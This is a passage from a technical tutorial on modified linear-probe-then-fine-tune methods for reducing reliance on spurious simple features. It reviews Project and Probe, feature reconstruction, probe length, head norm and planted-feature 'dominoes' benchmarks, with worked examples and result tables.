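Suppose two heads must each give $(3, 1)$ a score of 10. Without the penalty and with the smallest possible weights, both are $(3, 1)$. With the penalty they might become $(5, -5)$ and $(1, 7)$, which have a dot product of −30. (Linear heads can lower the dot product without limit in this way, so their weights need a cap.) The two heads still agree on the training animals, but they give an animal in the wrong place scores of −20 and 4, so one head is now right and the other is more wrong than before. Averaging them gives $(3, 1)$ again, which undoes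 the benefit, so someone has to choose between them.

Teney and colleagues accept this, arguing that if bird shapes and blue skies predict the label "bird" equally well, the training data give no reason to prefer one over the other. Their method leaves the choice between classifiers until after training. Researchers can then choose one using a small labelled OOD validation set, or an expert can inspect which parts of the images affect each classifier.

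The method works well on constructed data. Teney and colleagues made images from four blocks, each of which perfectly predicted the label: a handwritten digit (MNIST), a house number (SVHN), an item of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and a CIFAR-10 photograph. Without the penalty, networks trained from 32 different random starts all used only the handwritten digit, and scored about 50% when only one of the other blocks predicted the label. With the penalty, the best of 96 networks scored 84.7% on house numbers, 71.7% on clothes and 61.7% on photographs. Networks trained on images where only that block predicted the label scored 89.7%, 77.4% and 68.7%. All these networks worked on raw pixels, so the experiment does not show what the penalty does on a frozen encoder.

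A test with a frozen ResNet-50 was less clear. The Biased Activity Recognition dataset has photographs of six activities whose settings change at test time, for example from climbing rock to climbing ice. Without the penalty, 64 classifiers averaged 62.0% and the best reached 64.9%. With it, they averaged 64.4% and the best reached 67.1%. The penalty raised both figures by more than two points but did not widen the gap between them. A simple penalty on the squared size of the classifiers' output scores did about as well, averaging 64.3% with a best of 67.0%.

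The "best" classifier in these figures is the one that did best on the test data. An engineer would have to find it with a validation set. With 100 labelled images, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of almost five points, which is more than the gap between the best classifier and the average one. A small validation set is enough when the classifiers differ by tens of points, as with the four blocks, but probably not for the activity photographs.

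Teney and colleagues checked that they had not just picked a lucky classifier by choosing on test data. They took the classifier that did best on the paintings in PACS, a set of images in four visual styles, and tested it on photographs from another dataset. It reached an AUC of 79.7%, compared with 74.6% for the classifier chosen in the same way from those trained without the penalty.

### Project and Probe

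Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Project and Probe*, use a few labelled examples from the new distribution, called the target, to combine directions instead of choosing among finished heads. The encoder stays frozen, and the method has three steps:

1. On the original training data, fit a weight vector $\Pi_1$ that predicts the label as well as possible.
2. Fit $\Pi_2$ in the same way, but orthogonal to $\Pi_1$. Continue until there are $d$ directions, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones.
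3. Replace each target example's features with its $d$ scores along these directions, and fit a linear head on those scores.

In the cow example, the first direction is $(3, 1)$. The only orthogonal direction, $(1, -3)$, separates shape from background, although it looks useless in training because every training animal scores 0 on it. If the target examples include animals in the wrong place, the final head can subtract three times $(1, -3)$ from $(3, 1)$ to get $(0, 10)$, which uses only shape. Both stages are linear, so the result is a single head on the original features, and an engineer could start fine-tuning from it.

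Keeping fewer directions makes the head easier to fit but may discard one it needs. Chen and colleagues prove that, up to constants and a term that does not depend on $d$, the head's excess error on the target is at most

$$\lVert (I - \mathbf{\Pi}_d)\, w_T \rVert + \sqrt{\frac{d}{M}}$$

Here $w_T$ is the best head for the target, $\mathbf{\Pi}_d$ projects onto the $d$ directions, and $M$ is the number of target examples. The first term is the part of $w_T$ that the chosen directions miss. With 64 examples, the second term is 0.125 for one direction and 4 for 1,024 directions. Larger shifts tend to need more directions. On Waterbirds and CelebA, one direction worked well when the target had the same spurious correlation as the training data, but targets from the minority groups needed more.

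The improvement is largest when target labels are scarce. With one labelled target image per class, the method scored 91.2% on Living-17, compared with 87.1% for an ordinary head fitted to the same images. With five per class, the scores were 99.2% and 98.8%. On FMoW, a set of satellite images, the method scored 20.2% against the ordinary head's 17.5% with one image per class, and 37.2% against 35.1% with five.

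The method needs more labels than these comparisons suggest, because Chen and colleagues also used a target validation set to choose $d$, the learning rate and the weight decay. Tuning $d$ also gives their method an advantage over an ordinary probe. Keeping every direction only rotates the features, so for an encoder with 1,024 features, one of the six values of $d$ they tried amounts to an ordinary probe, and the tuned method should rarely do worse than that. Even so, the four-point improvement on Living-17 with one image per class is much larger than the standard errors.

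The method takes so little compute that Chen and colleagues completed nearly 30,000 runs on stored features within 24 hours, using four CPUs. They left combining the method with encoder fine-tuning for future work.

### Recovering the features from the scores

In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) propose that linear heads prefer simple features because a trained encoder represents them many times over and complex ones only a few times. To test this feature replication hypothesis, they trained a small network to tell handwritten 1s from 5s on coloured backgrounds, mostly red for 1s and green for 5s. The colour ranges overlapped, so shape was the better predictor. Yet 26 of the network's 32 features had a correlation of more than 90% with colour, and only four with shape.

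For a linear head, having many copies of a feature is equivalent to having one large feature. Nine copies of size 1, each with a weight of $a$, add $9a$ to the score and $9a^2$ to the squared length of the weights. One feature of size 3 with a weight of $3a$ adds the same amounts to both. The large background feature in the cow example could therefore stand for nine small ones. This somewhat supports the conjecture that simple features are larger in practice, although the evidence comes from a four-layer network trained on the task itself, not from a large pretrained encoder.

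Their remedy, the feature reconstruction regulariser, requires that the features be recoverable from the class scores. With the head's weights in a matrix $W$ and a second matrix $\phi$ that maps the scores back to features, the head's loss is

$$L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, \lVert h - \phi\, W^\top h \rVert_p$$

Gradient descent fits $W$ and $\phi$ together. If the head does not use a feature that varies independently of the others, the scores contain no information about it, so the reconstruction error is large.

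The norm $p$ determines whether extra copies of a feature add to the penalty. If the penalty summed squared errors over features, 26 copies of colour would count 26 times and pull the head towards colour. Addepalli and colleagues use either the sum of absolute errors, which has the same weakness, or the maximum norm, which counts only the worst-reconstructed feature, so extra copies add nothing.

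They analyse the maximum norm in a model with two equally predictive features, one of which has $d$ copies. The maximum-margin head gives the copies a total weight of $2d/(d+1)$ and the other feature $2/(d+1)$, which is 1.67 and 0.33 for five copies. The head with the lowest reconstruction error gives both features the same weight. The published proof leaves out the correlation between the two features at one step, but including it does not change the result. On the coloured digits, refitting the head with the regulariser raised accuracy on randomly coloured backgrounds from 59.1% to 64.9%.

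"Invertible" in the paper's title is too strong, since ten class scores cannot determine a thousand features. The penalty also has no effect if the features never vary separately. If every cow has features $(3, 1)$ and every camel $(-3, -1)$, any nonzero score determines both features, so the penalty is zero whichever feature the head uses. The penalty can help when cows on the same grass differ in shape, because the head's scores must carry information about shape to keep the penalty low.

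### Fine-tuning after reconstruction

The full procedure has three stages:

1. Train the whole network on the task with cross-entropy.
2. Freeze the encoder and refit the head with the reconstruction penalty.
3. Freeze the head and $\phi$, and fine-tune the encoder with cross-entropy and the same penalty.

The head stays frozen in the last stage because the encoder could otherwise satisfy the penalty by producing many copies of one simple feature, which would be easy to reconstruct. LP-FT skips the first stage and keeps training the head in the last stage.

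Addepalli and colleagues tested the procedure on pairs of images, each a CIFAR-10 photograph and an MNIST digit that both always indicate the label. One ResNet-18 processed the photograph and another the digit, and a single linear head took the features from both networks. At test time, they replaced the digit's features with their average over the dataset, so only the photograph was informative. The table gives accuracy on this test. "Reconstruction" means cross-entropy plus the penalty.

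| Head | Further training | Accuracy from the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 52.7% |
| Ordinary | Cross-entropy, whole network | 53.3% |
| Ordinary | Reconstruction, encoder only | 60.0% |
| Reconstruction | None | 59.1% |
| Reconstruction | Cross-entropy, whole network | 61.8% |
| Reconstruction | Cross-entropy, encoder only | 63.7% |
| Reconstruction | Reconstruction, whole network | 62.1% |
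| Reconstruction | Reconstruction, encoder only | 68.1% |

A head fitted with the digits shuffled, so that they no longer indicated the label, scored 65.1% on the same frozen features. Refitting with the penalty therefore recovers about half of the improvement that a better head could achieve. A head trained with a more direct push for variety, which made the weight vectors of different classes closer to orthogonal and equal in length, scored only 52.9%.

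The most relevant comparison for modified LP-FT is ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network from each head. The better head's advantage grew slightly, from 6.4 points before fine-tuning to 8.4 points afterwards.

The conditions were favourable, however. The network had already trained on the same data for 500 passes and classified 99.8% of ID test images correctly, which probably left little error to drive further changes. The two encoders were also separate, so the digit features could not come to represent the photograph. They could do so in a single pretrained encoder, and that possibility was the main objection to the argument that an unbalanced head gives the core feature too little training signal.

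### Results on DomainBed

DomainBed is a benchmark of image datasets, each divided into several domains, such as photographs and sketches. A network trains on all but one domain and is tested on the one left out. Addepalli and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and chose settings using data from the training domains.

| Dataset | Standard training | Head refitted with penalty | Encoder then fine-tuned |
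|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| VLCS | 77.5% | 76.6% | 77.6% |
| OfficeHome | 66.5% | 68.4% | 69.4% |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1% | 53.7% | 54.1% |
| DomainNet | 40.9% | 44.2% | 45.1% |
| Average | 63.3% | 65.7% | 66.8% |

TerraIncognita, a dataset of photographs from wildlife cameras at different sites, accounts for nearly half of the improvement. Without it, the average improvement falls from 3.4 points to 2.3. SWAD, a method that averages a network's weights over the course of training, reached 66.9% on its own and 67.9% with the regulariser.

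Replacing the decoder $\phi$ with a more powerful two-layer network lowered the refitted head's average on three of the datasets from 69.3% to 67.6%. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that a stronger decoder can reconstruct a complex feature from less information in the scores, so the head has less need to use that feature.

The networks with the regulariser also trained for thousands of extra steps. The main results do not include an ordinary head refitted and fine-tuned on the same schedule, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the regulariser. They also do not include ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network from the modified head. The only evidence that the modified head's benefit survives such training comes from the pairs of photographs and digits.

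### More information and the right information

A head that uses more features is not necessarily better. In the model with five copies, suppose the copied feature is spurious and both features have a label-signed value of 1 in training. At test time, the spurious feature might vanish or reverse:

| Test data | Score of maximum-margin head | Score of reconstruction head |
|---|---|---|
| Copied feature vanishes | 0.33 | 1 |
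| Copied feature reverses | −1.33 | 0 |
| Single feature reverses | 1.33 | 0 |

Equal weights give a safer margin if the copied feature vanishes, but only a tie if it reverses. If the copied feature is the core one, as darkness was for the ravens and owls, the single feature may reverse instead. The maximum-margin head is then right, while the reconstruction head's equal weights leave it no better than chance. Using more features spreads the risk, but it still requires knowing which features are reliable.

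Addepalli and colleagues rely for part of this on their first stage, which trains the whole network on the task and so should leave mostly features that are relevant to the label. They say they have not explored how the method handles severely irrelevant features. This is a serious gap for LP-FT, because a pretrained encoder may also represent lighting or camera angle, and the penalty would push the head to preserve that information in its class scores. The first stage also does nothing to prevent the network from learning features that are relevant to the label but spurious.

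Teney and colleagues consider outside information necessary, and Chen and colleagues get it from labelled target examples. Trivedi and colleagues offer no way to tell core features from spurious ones within a soup, so their method can only reduce dependence on any single set of features.

### Choosing among the methods

The methods differ most in the extra data they require and in whether anyone has tested fine-tuning from the resulting head.

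| Method | Data beyond the training and ID validation sets | Cost | Fine-tuning from the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head soup | None | 5 to 20 linear heads on stored features | Tested on real and constructed data |
| Gradient-alignment penalty | OOD examples or expert inspection, to choose a classifier | Up to 96 small networks, trained in parallel on a laptop GPU | Not tested |
| Project and Probe | Labelled target examples, plus a target validation set | Two linear layers on stored features | Not tested |
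| Feature reconstruction | None | One extra matrix while fitting the head, after a full training run on the task | Tested on constructed data; on DomainBed, only with the head frozen |

When there are some labelled examples from the target, but too few for a balanced refit, Project and Probe is the most direct choice because those examples determine which directions the head uses.

Without such examples, an engineer can easily try a soup on stored features, but should compare it with a single head trained at a lower learning rate. There is better evidence that the benefit of feature reconstruction survives fine-tuning. To use feature reconstruction in LP-FT, an engineer would have to skip the method's first stage and fit the head on the pretrained encoder, which Addepalli and colleagues did not test. A small penalty is a safer starting point, since a large one could force the head to preserve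 features unrelated to the task.

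## Fine-tuning from the modified head

The second stage of modified LP-FT is ordinary fine-tuning on the cross-entropy loss. It omits the perturbations, averaging or penalties used to train the head, so nothing in this stage preserves the modification. How much of the modification remains depends mostly on how far training moves the network from its starting point.

### The procedure

1. Copy the head's weights and offsets into the network's final layer. If the fit used rescaled features, with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for feature $j$, divide each weight $w_j$ by $\sigma_j$ and subtract $\sum_j w_j\mu_j/\sigma_j$ from the offset. Then run a few hundred examples through the network and confirm that it gives the same predictions as the probe.
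2. Choose several learning rates, starting well below the usual rate for fine-tuning and rising by a factor of about three each time.
3. Freeze the batch normalisation layers, if the encoder has any.
4. Train for a few epochs (passes over the training data) at each rate, and save the network after every epoch.
5. Compare the saved networks with the starting one on validation accuracy, on worst-group accuracy if there are group labels, and on CKA.

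Trivedi and colleagues probed for 200 epochs at a learning rate of 30, then fine-tuned for 20 epochs at a rate of $3 \times 10^{-7}$ on DomainNet and apparently $10^{-5}$ on Living-17 and CIFAR-10. They used the same rates for ordinary and modified heads. The probing rate will not suit every encoder. The head's gradient is proportional to the features, so a rate that works for small features can make training diverge on large ones.

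They stress that the network has to stay close to the probed solution, and they use small learning rates and frozen batch normalisation to keep it there, but they do not report separate results for each. They also do not say clearly whether they froze batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, where the encoder moved furthest.

On DomainNet, plain fine-tuning used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, a thousand times that of LP-FT, so the difference in their CKA scores may be due as much to the learning rate as to the head.

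A batch normalisation layer subtracts a mean from each feature, divides by a standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. In training mode it computes the mean and standard deviation from the current batch, while in evaluation mode it uses stored averages. If the head was fitted to features from an encoder in evaluation mode, switching to training mode changes the encoder's features before the first update, so they no longer match the ones the head was fitted to. Freezing only the learned scale and offset does not prevent this, so the layers should also stay in evaluation mode. Most transformers use layer normalisation instead, which treats each example separately and behaves the same way in both modes.

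### How long to probe

Probing for longer usually leaves less error for fine-tuning to correct, so the encoder changes less. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to Prepare Your Task Head for Finetuning*, express this as a bound on how far the features move:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_T - h_0 \rVert \ \le\ c \cdot \mathbb{E}\,\lVert e_y - p_0 \rVert$$

Here $h_0$ and $h_T$ are an example's features before and after fine-tuning, $p_0$ is the list of the probed network's class probabilities, and $e_y$ is the list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. With two classes and a probability of 0.9 on the correct one, the distance between $p_0$ and $e_y$ is 0.14. The constant $c$ grows with the learning rate, the number of epochs and the size of the head. The proof assumes that the error keeps shrinking during fine-tuning and that the features respond to changes in the encoder's weights in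 nearly the same way throughout. The bound only caps how far the features can move, and Ren and colleagues call it loose.

They recommend leaving some error on purpose. If the pretrained features are good but not ideal, a moderate change can separate the classes without badly distorting the features. They tried probing for different numbers of epochs, from 0 to 200, and chose the number that gave the highest validation accuracy after fine-tuning. They also tried label smoothing, which replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with something like 0.95, so that even a fully trained probe leaves some error. The table shows four of their ten combinations of pretraining and task, with test accuracy after fine-tuning in the last four columns. Flowers is a set of photographs of 102 kinds of flower.

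| Pretraining | New task | Probe's training accuracy | No probing | 200 epochs | Best number of epochs | 200 epochs, smoothed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, without labels | Flowers | 59.7% | 77.0% | 84.9% | 86.8% | 86.9% |
| ImageNet, with labels | STL-10 | 96.3% | 97.5% | 97.4% | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| ImageNet, with labels | CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 84.7% | 84.3% | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-10, with labels | Flowers | 7.0% | 60.7% | 44.0% | 63.7% | 42.3% |

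Choosing the number of probing epochs helped in all ten cases, but in seven it gained less than a point over the better of no probing and 200 epochs. In the last row, the pretrained features barely distinguish the flowers, and long probing does serious harm.

Another experiment, on STL-10, supports the idea that the leftover error matters. With an encoder pretrained on labelled ImageNet, smoothing the labels only during probing raised validation accuracy from 97.6% to 97.9%. Smoothing them in both stages, which removes the leftover error again, gave 97.7%. Smoothing them only during fine-tuning gave 97.0%, because the network had to become less confident than the probe had made it, which moved the features in the wrong direction.

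These results concern ordinary accuracy, not shortcuts, and stopping a probe early may be a bad idea when the simple feature is spurious. In the cow and camel example, the label-signed features are $(3, 1)$ for animals in their usual place and $(-3, 1)$ for the 5% in the wrong place. The ordinary probe relies most on the background at the start of training and classifies the misplaced animals correctly only much later.

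Label smoothing leaves some error without that drawback, at least in this example. With a target of 0.95, the loss is lowest when every animal gets a score of $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$. The only solution to $3a + b = 2.94$ and $-3a + b = 2.94$ is $a = 0$ and $b = 2.94$, so the fully trained head ignores the background. This works because shape predicts the label perfectly here. If the shape feature were noisy, no head could meet every target, and the background would probably regain some weight.

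### When the modified head leaves more error

A modified probe often fits the training data less well than an ordinary one. The bound above therefore allows the encoder to change more during fine-tuning, and it may move back towards the simple feature.

Trivedi and colleagues' measurements on two datasets fit the idea that a less accurate head makes the encoder move more. On CIFAR-10, CKA after fine-tuning was 0.785 from the ordinary head, about 0.775 from the heads with the three smaller UDP budgets, and 0.738 from the head with the largest budget, which was also the least accurate. On Living-17, it was 0.989 from the ordinary head and 0.985, 0.984 and 0.982 from soups of 5, 10 and 20, whose accuracy as probes fell in the same order. On DomainNet, by contrast, the encoder moved slightly less from the VAT and soup heads, even though they were less accurate than the ordinary one. All these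 differences are small, and CKA cannot show whether a feature that moved became more or less like the background.

The head is a more definite concern. On a frozen encoder, continued training with plain cross-entropy leads any head towards the ordinary probe's solution. Suppose a modified probe has given the head $(0.2, 1.4)$, which classifies every cow and camel correctly. An animal in its usual place scores 2.0, and one in the wrong place scores 0.8. The errors in their predicted probabilities are 0.12 and 0.31, and the direction of the next update is

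$$0.95 \cdot 0.12 \cdot (3, 1) + 0.05 \cdot 0.31 \cdot (-3, 1) \approx (0.29,\ 0.13)$$

The background weight grows more than twice as fast as the shape weight. With a step size of 1 and the encoder frozen, the score of a misplaced animal drops from 0.8 to 0.05 after one update and to −0.06 after two. The score becomes positive again at the sixth update, once the shape weight has grown enough. If the shape feature is noisy, the score might never recover, because the ordinary probe might also get those animals wrong.

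The label-smoothed head $(0, 2.94)$ also gains weight on the background under the same training, but it stays correct throughout because its weight on shape is large enough from the start. The head's balance and size therefore both matter.

Low learning rates protect the modification by slowing the head's return. If both stages used plain gradient descent with the same batch size and had gradients of equal size, the head on DomainNet would move about a billion times less during fine-tuning than during probing, so it would be practically frozen. Someone who needs a higher rate for the encoder can freeze the head explicitly. Addepalli and colleagues did this and got slightly better results than from training the whole network. Freezing is only a partial safeguard, because the encoder can still learn the background through the coordinates that used to represent shape.

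### The size of the head

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, analysed the effect of the head's size. They used the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's scores for another. It compares the slopes of the two examples' scores with respect to all the network's weights. The kernel is accurate as long as training changes the weights so little that these slopes stay nearly constant.

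For a network with features $h(x)$ and a starting head $V_0$, they split the kernel between the examples $x$ and $x'$ into two parts:

$$K(x, x') = \underbrace{(h(x)\cdot h(x') + 1)\, I}_{\text{through the head}} \ +\ \underbrace{V_0\, K_h(x, x')\, V_0^\top}_{\text{through the encoder}}$$

$K_h$ is the corresponding kernel for the features, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The change in the scores is the learning rate times the sum, over all training examples $x'$, of $K(x, x')$ multiplied by the error $e_y - p_0$. The starting head appears only in the second part, which is the encoder's, and appears there twice, so a head ten times as large makes that part a hundred times as large.

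The split helps explain what happens to a modified head. For two cows in their usual place, with the head $(0.2, 1.4)$ and an encoder with one weight of 1 per feature, the head's part of the kernel is $9 + 1 + 1 = 11$, where the background contributes 9, shape 1 and the offset 1. The encoder's part is $0.2^2 \cdot 9 + 1.4^2 \cdot 1 = 2.32$, of which the background contributes 16%. Training the head therefore strengthens the background, while training the encoder mainly strengthens shape. Multiplying the head by five leaves the head's part at 11 and raises the encoder's part to 58, so shape then dominates the update. If the head favored the background instead, making it larger would amplify that preference in the same way.

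The head's size also affects how far the features move. If a feature's weight in the head is 3, raising the score by 1 through that feature takes a change of 0.33, and if the weight is 0.3, it takes 3.3. Tomihari and Sato conclude that large heads reduce feature change. In the bound of Ren and colleagues, by contrast, a larger head raises $c$. That bound assumes a fixed number of steps, and each step moves the features further when the head is larger. A larger head reduces the total movement only if training needs fewer steps to remove the error or uses a smaller learning rate.

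Probing tends to produce large heads. Once a head classifies most examples correctly, scaling up its weights lowers the cross-entropy loss, and probing can change nothing but the head. Tomihari and Sato measured this with RoBERTa-base, a pretrained language model, on two small tasks about whether one text follows from another, CommitmentBank and RTE:

| Task | Method | Norm of the head after training | Change in features |
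|---|---|---|---|
| CommitmentBank | Fine-tuning | 0.96 | 22.1 |
| CommitmentBank | LP-FT | 24.8 | 12.0 |
| RTE | Fine-tuning | 0.78 | 21.6 |
| RTE | LP-FT | 31.0 | 4.7 |

LP-FT used a tenth of the learning rate on CommitmentBank but the same rate on RTE, so the learning rate cannot explain the fourfold difference on RTE. The starting heads were also multiplied by factors from 0.1 to 100 to separate the effect of their size from that of their direction. Larger heads almost always led to smaller changes in the features, and a probed head led to smaller changes than a random one of the same size.

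LP-FT scored best on five of eight language tasks, plain fine-tuning scored best on two, and one was a tie. Most of the differences are within the variation between runs. The clearest improvement was on SST-2, a set of film reviews, from 92.4% to 94.5%. On RTE, where guessing would score about 50%, the probe alone scored only 57.7% and LP-FT scored 76.8%. A modified probe would have little useful information to draw on in such a task, because most of what the network needs is not yet available to a linear head.

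They also combined probing with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the pretrained weight matrices fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Probing before LoRA raised accuracy from 50.9% to 94.2% on SST-2 and from 68.4% to 87.8% on MRPC, a set of sentence pairs. The accuracies without probing were identical across runs, so they probably reflect failed training rather than LoRA's normal performance.

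This analysis is a reason to record the norm of every starting head in modified LP-FT. VAT, strong UDP and undertrained soups can all produce small heads, which may then differ from an ordinary probe in both direction and size. Rescaling the heads to the same norm before fine-tuning would isolate the effect of direction. There is no general rule for the best size, but a very large head starts fine-tuning with almost no error except on the examples it misclassifies, some of which may be mislabelled.

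### Confidence and temperature scaling

A large head produces large scores and therefore probabilities close to 0 or 1. Temperature scaling corrects this after training by dividing all scores by a number $T$, chosen to give the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. It never changes which class has the highest score.

On RTE, temperature scaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 21.7% to 5.5% for LP-FT, and from 21.2% to 5.1% for plain fine-tuning. The average gaps were similar for the two methods, even though LP-FT had a head forty times as large. The worst gap in any range of confidence better supports the concern about head size. Before scaling, it was 64% for LP-FT and 53% for fine-tuning, and scaling lowered these to 14% and 26%.

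The division by $T$ belongs after fine-tuning. Dividing the head's weights and offsets by $T$ beforehand gives the same probabilities at that point, but it shrinks the head and changes the fine-tuning that follows. A $T$ chosen on ID data may also be wrong for OOD data, where networks are often more overconfident.

### Intervening during fine-tuning or afterwards

On constructed images where a digit is the simple feature, Trivedi and colleagues found that VAT and UDP worked less well when applied only during fine-tuning than when applied only during probing, even though fine-tuning can undo a modification made during probing. Accuracy on randomly paired images was up to four points lower for UDP, and the loss was smaller for VAT. They explain this with the gradient argument that a head relying on the simple feature passes little signal to the encoder about the complex one.

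A simpler explanation is that the probe trains for many epochs at a high learning rate, while fine-tuning is short and may use a very low one, so a penalty applied only during fine-tuning can do little to change the head. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that using the penalties in both stages may work better still, but they report no results for this. Addepalli and colleagues got their best result by using their own penalty in both stages.

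Another of Trivedi and colleagues' results favours intervening during fine-tuning. On DomainNet, they tried RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotations and colour shifts to the training images. Using it only during fine-tuning raised OOD accuracy from 79.9% to 81.0%, while using VAT only during probing gave 80.1% and using both gave 80.6%. This shows that changes to fine-tuning can still help, but it does not reverse the result for UDP, because RandAugment varies the images and not the stored features.

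A correction can also come after fine-tuning. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, remove part of what fine-tuning changed in a language model. For each weight matrix they compute the update $\Delta W = W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}}$ and write it as a sum of simple matrices in order of size, known as its singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

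They keep the first $k$ terms and add them back to $W_{\text{base}}$ without further training. They hypothesize that the largest terms contain most of what the model learned about the task, while the smaller ones contain most of its response to shortcuts.

The experiments covered three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and four classification datasets. In CivilComments, mentions of certain groups of people correlate with the label "toxic", and in the other three datasets shared words correlate with the label. Keeping between 5% and 20% of the terms narrowed the accuracy gap between the majority and minority groups by 23% to 68% across all twelve combinations of model and dataset, and lowered accuracy by less than two points. (The abstract gives the reduction on CivilComments as up to five times, but 68% is only about three times.) Keeping the smallest terms or a random selection worked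 less well.

Removing so much of the update also partly returns the model to its state before fine-tuning, when it may never have used the shortcut. In an extreme case, Sun and Troitskii fine-tuned a model on film reviews where a marker at the start of the text always gave away the label. Accuracy on a balanced test fell from 88% before fine-tuning to 51% after. Keeping 5% of the terms brought it back to 87%, but only by undoing the fine-tuning. They describe their evidence as preliminary and do not claim to know how much of the improvement on the other datasets has the same cause. The method itself needs no group labels, but the results above use the best $k$ for each combination, and finding it requires measuring the gap between groups.

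None of these experiments started from a linear probe. In LP-FT, the pretrained network has no head for the new task, so truncation would naturally apply to the encoder's update. Any reliance of the probed head on the spurious feature would remain. Truncation could therefore complement a modified probe by removing shortcuts the encoder learns during fine-tuning, but could not replace one.

Refitting the head at the end, by contrast, corrects the head and leaves the encoder unchanged. *FACT* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds such a step to LP-FT for tasks with few labelled images. After probing and fine-tuning, it freezes the encoder again and trains a small new classifier on randomly altered copies of the encoder's features to limit overfitting. The new classifier learns from the same images as the fine-tuned network, so if the background predicts the label in those images, the classifier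 can learn the same shortcut. To correct for a spurious feature, the last step needs balanced data, as in deep feature reweighting.

### Common failures

Comparing the saved networks reveals most failures in the second stage. Some signs of failure involve worst-group accuracy, and a few hundred examples with group labels are enough to detect a large drop in it.

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
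| Predictions differ from the probe's before any training | Batch normalisation is in training mode, or the copied head ignores the rescaling of the features | Use evaluation mode; fold the rescaling into the weights and offset |
| Validation accuracy and CKA both drop in the first epoch | The learning rate is too high | Divide the rate by ten and restart from the probe |
| Accuracy stays at the probe's level and CKA stays at 1 | The rate is too low, or the probe left almost no error | Raise the rate; smooth the labels during probing only |
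| Worst-group accuracy starts high and then falls | The head is returning to the ordinary probe's solution | Freeze the head, stop earlier, or apply the penalty in both stages |
| Worst-group accuracy falls even with a frozen head | The encoder is learning the spurious feature | Lower the rate; refit the head on balanced data afterwards |
| Plain fine-tuning is clearly more accurate, even ID | The pretrained features do not suit the task | Probe for fewer epochs, or skip probing |
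| Accuracy is good but confidence is too high | The head is large | Apply temperature scaling after fine-tuning |
| Ordinary and modified heads give the same final results | Fine-tuning has erased the difference, or the probes hardly differed | Compare the two heads before fine-tuning; if they differ, lower the rate |

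## Tests with a planted simple feature

In natural photographs, nobody knows exactly which features are simple or how often they agree with the label. Trivedi and colleagues therefore first tested modified LP-FT on "dominoes", images that join a photograph to a handwritten digit. The photograph determines the label, and the digit is a simple feature. The researchers can choose how often the digit matches the label.

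### Building the dominoes

The idea comes from Shah and colleagues, who joined two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs to two digits from MNIST. They repeated the test with three choices of classes and digits. Each time, four convolutional networks relied only on the digit, and randomising the photographs left their AUC at 1.0. Trivedi and colleagues use all ten classes and vary how often the digit matches. To rebuild the dataset:

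1. Number the CIFAR-10 classes from 0 to 9 in their usual order, so that airplanes are 0, cars 1 and birds 2. Each class's number is its matching digit.
2. For every training photograph, draw a matching digit with probability 0.95, 0.99 or 1, which gives three training sets. Otherwise draw one of the other nine digits at random.
3. Pad the digit from 28 by 28 pixels to 32 by 32, copy it into all three colour channels and attach it to the photograph.
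4. From test photographs and test digits, build one set in which every digit matches and one with random digits. About 10% of the random digits match by chance.
5. For the OOD version, build the same two sets from STL-10 photographs, shrunk to 32 by 32. Leave out STL-10's monkeys, which have no class in CIFAR-10.

The padding, the even spread of mismatched digits, the full match in step 4 and the treatment of monkeys are conventional choices, not details from the paper. The encoder is the ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo-V2. Probing lasts 100 epochs and fine-tuning 20, with three runs per setting.

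### What the gap measures

Accuracy with random digits mixes two things, how well the network recognises photographs and how often the digit misleads it. Accuracy with matched digits helps to separate them. If $M$ is the accuracy with matched digits and $D$ the accuracy with mismatched ones, the accuracy with random digits is

$$R = 0.1\,M + 0.9\,D$$

A network that ignores the digit has $M = D$, so the gap $M - R$ is zero. A network that uses only the digit has $M$ near 100% and $D$ near zero, so the gap is close to 90 points.

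Part of the gap is correct inference from the training data, and only the rest is simplicity bias, so a gap alone does not prove that a network relies on the digit more than it should. In the 95% training set, a 2 appears with 95% of birds but only about 0.56% of cats, so it favours "bird" over "cat" by 171 to 1. At 99%, the odds are 891 to 1. A network that learned these probabilities correctly would follow the digit whenever the photograph favoured another class by smaller odds, and would make mistakes once the digits became random.

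Addepalli and colleagues replaced the digit with an average, which removes its evidence. Replacing it with a random digit instead adds false evidence, so a network that uses both halves of the image could do well on the first test and badly on the second.

### Results with ordinary heads

The table gives accuracy on the STL-10 dominoes for each level of match in training. "From scratch" means training the whole network without pretraining.

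| Method | 95%, matched | 95%, random | 99%, matched | 99%, random | 100%, matched | 100%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 91.6% | 79.1% | 93.9% | 78.6% | 95.1% | 77.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 98.1% | 60.2% | 99.3% | 36.3% | 97.9% | 27.0% |
| LP-FT | 97.9% | 84.2% | 94.8% | 78.1% | 95.9% | 75.5% |
| From scratch | 91.2% | 18.2% | 96.0% | 12.0% | 94.4% | 10.6% |

Fine-tuning from a random head makes the model rely heavily on the digit, with a gap that grows from 38 points to 71. Some of this reliance was unnecessary even at 95%, where LP-FT was slightly more accurate than fine-tuning when tested on CIFAR-10 dominoes with matched digits (99.0% against 98.7%) and 24 points more accurate on STL-10 dominoes with random digits.

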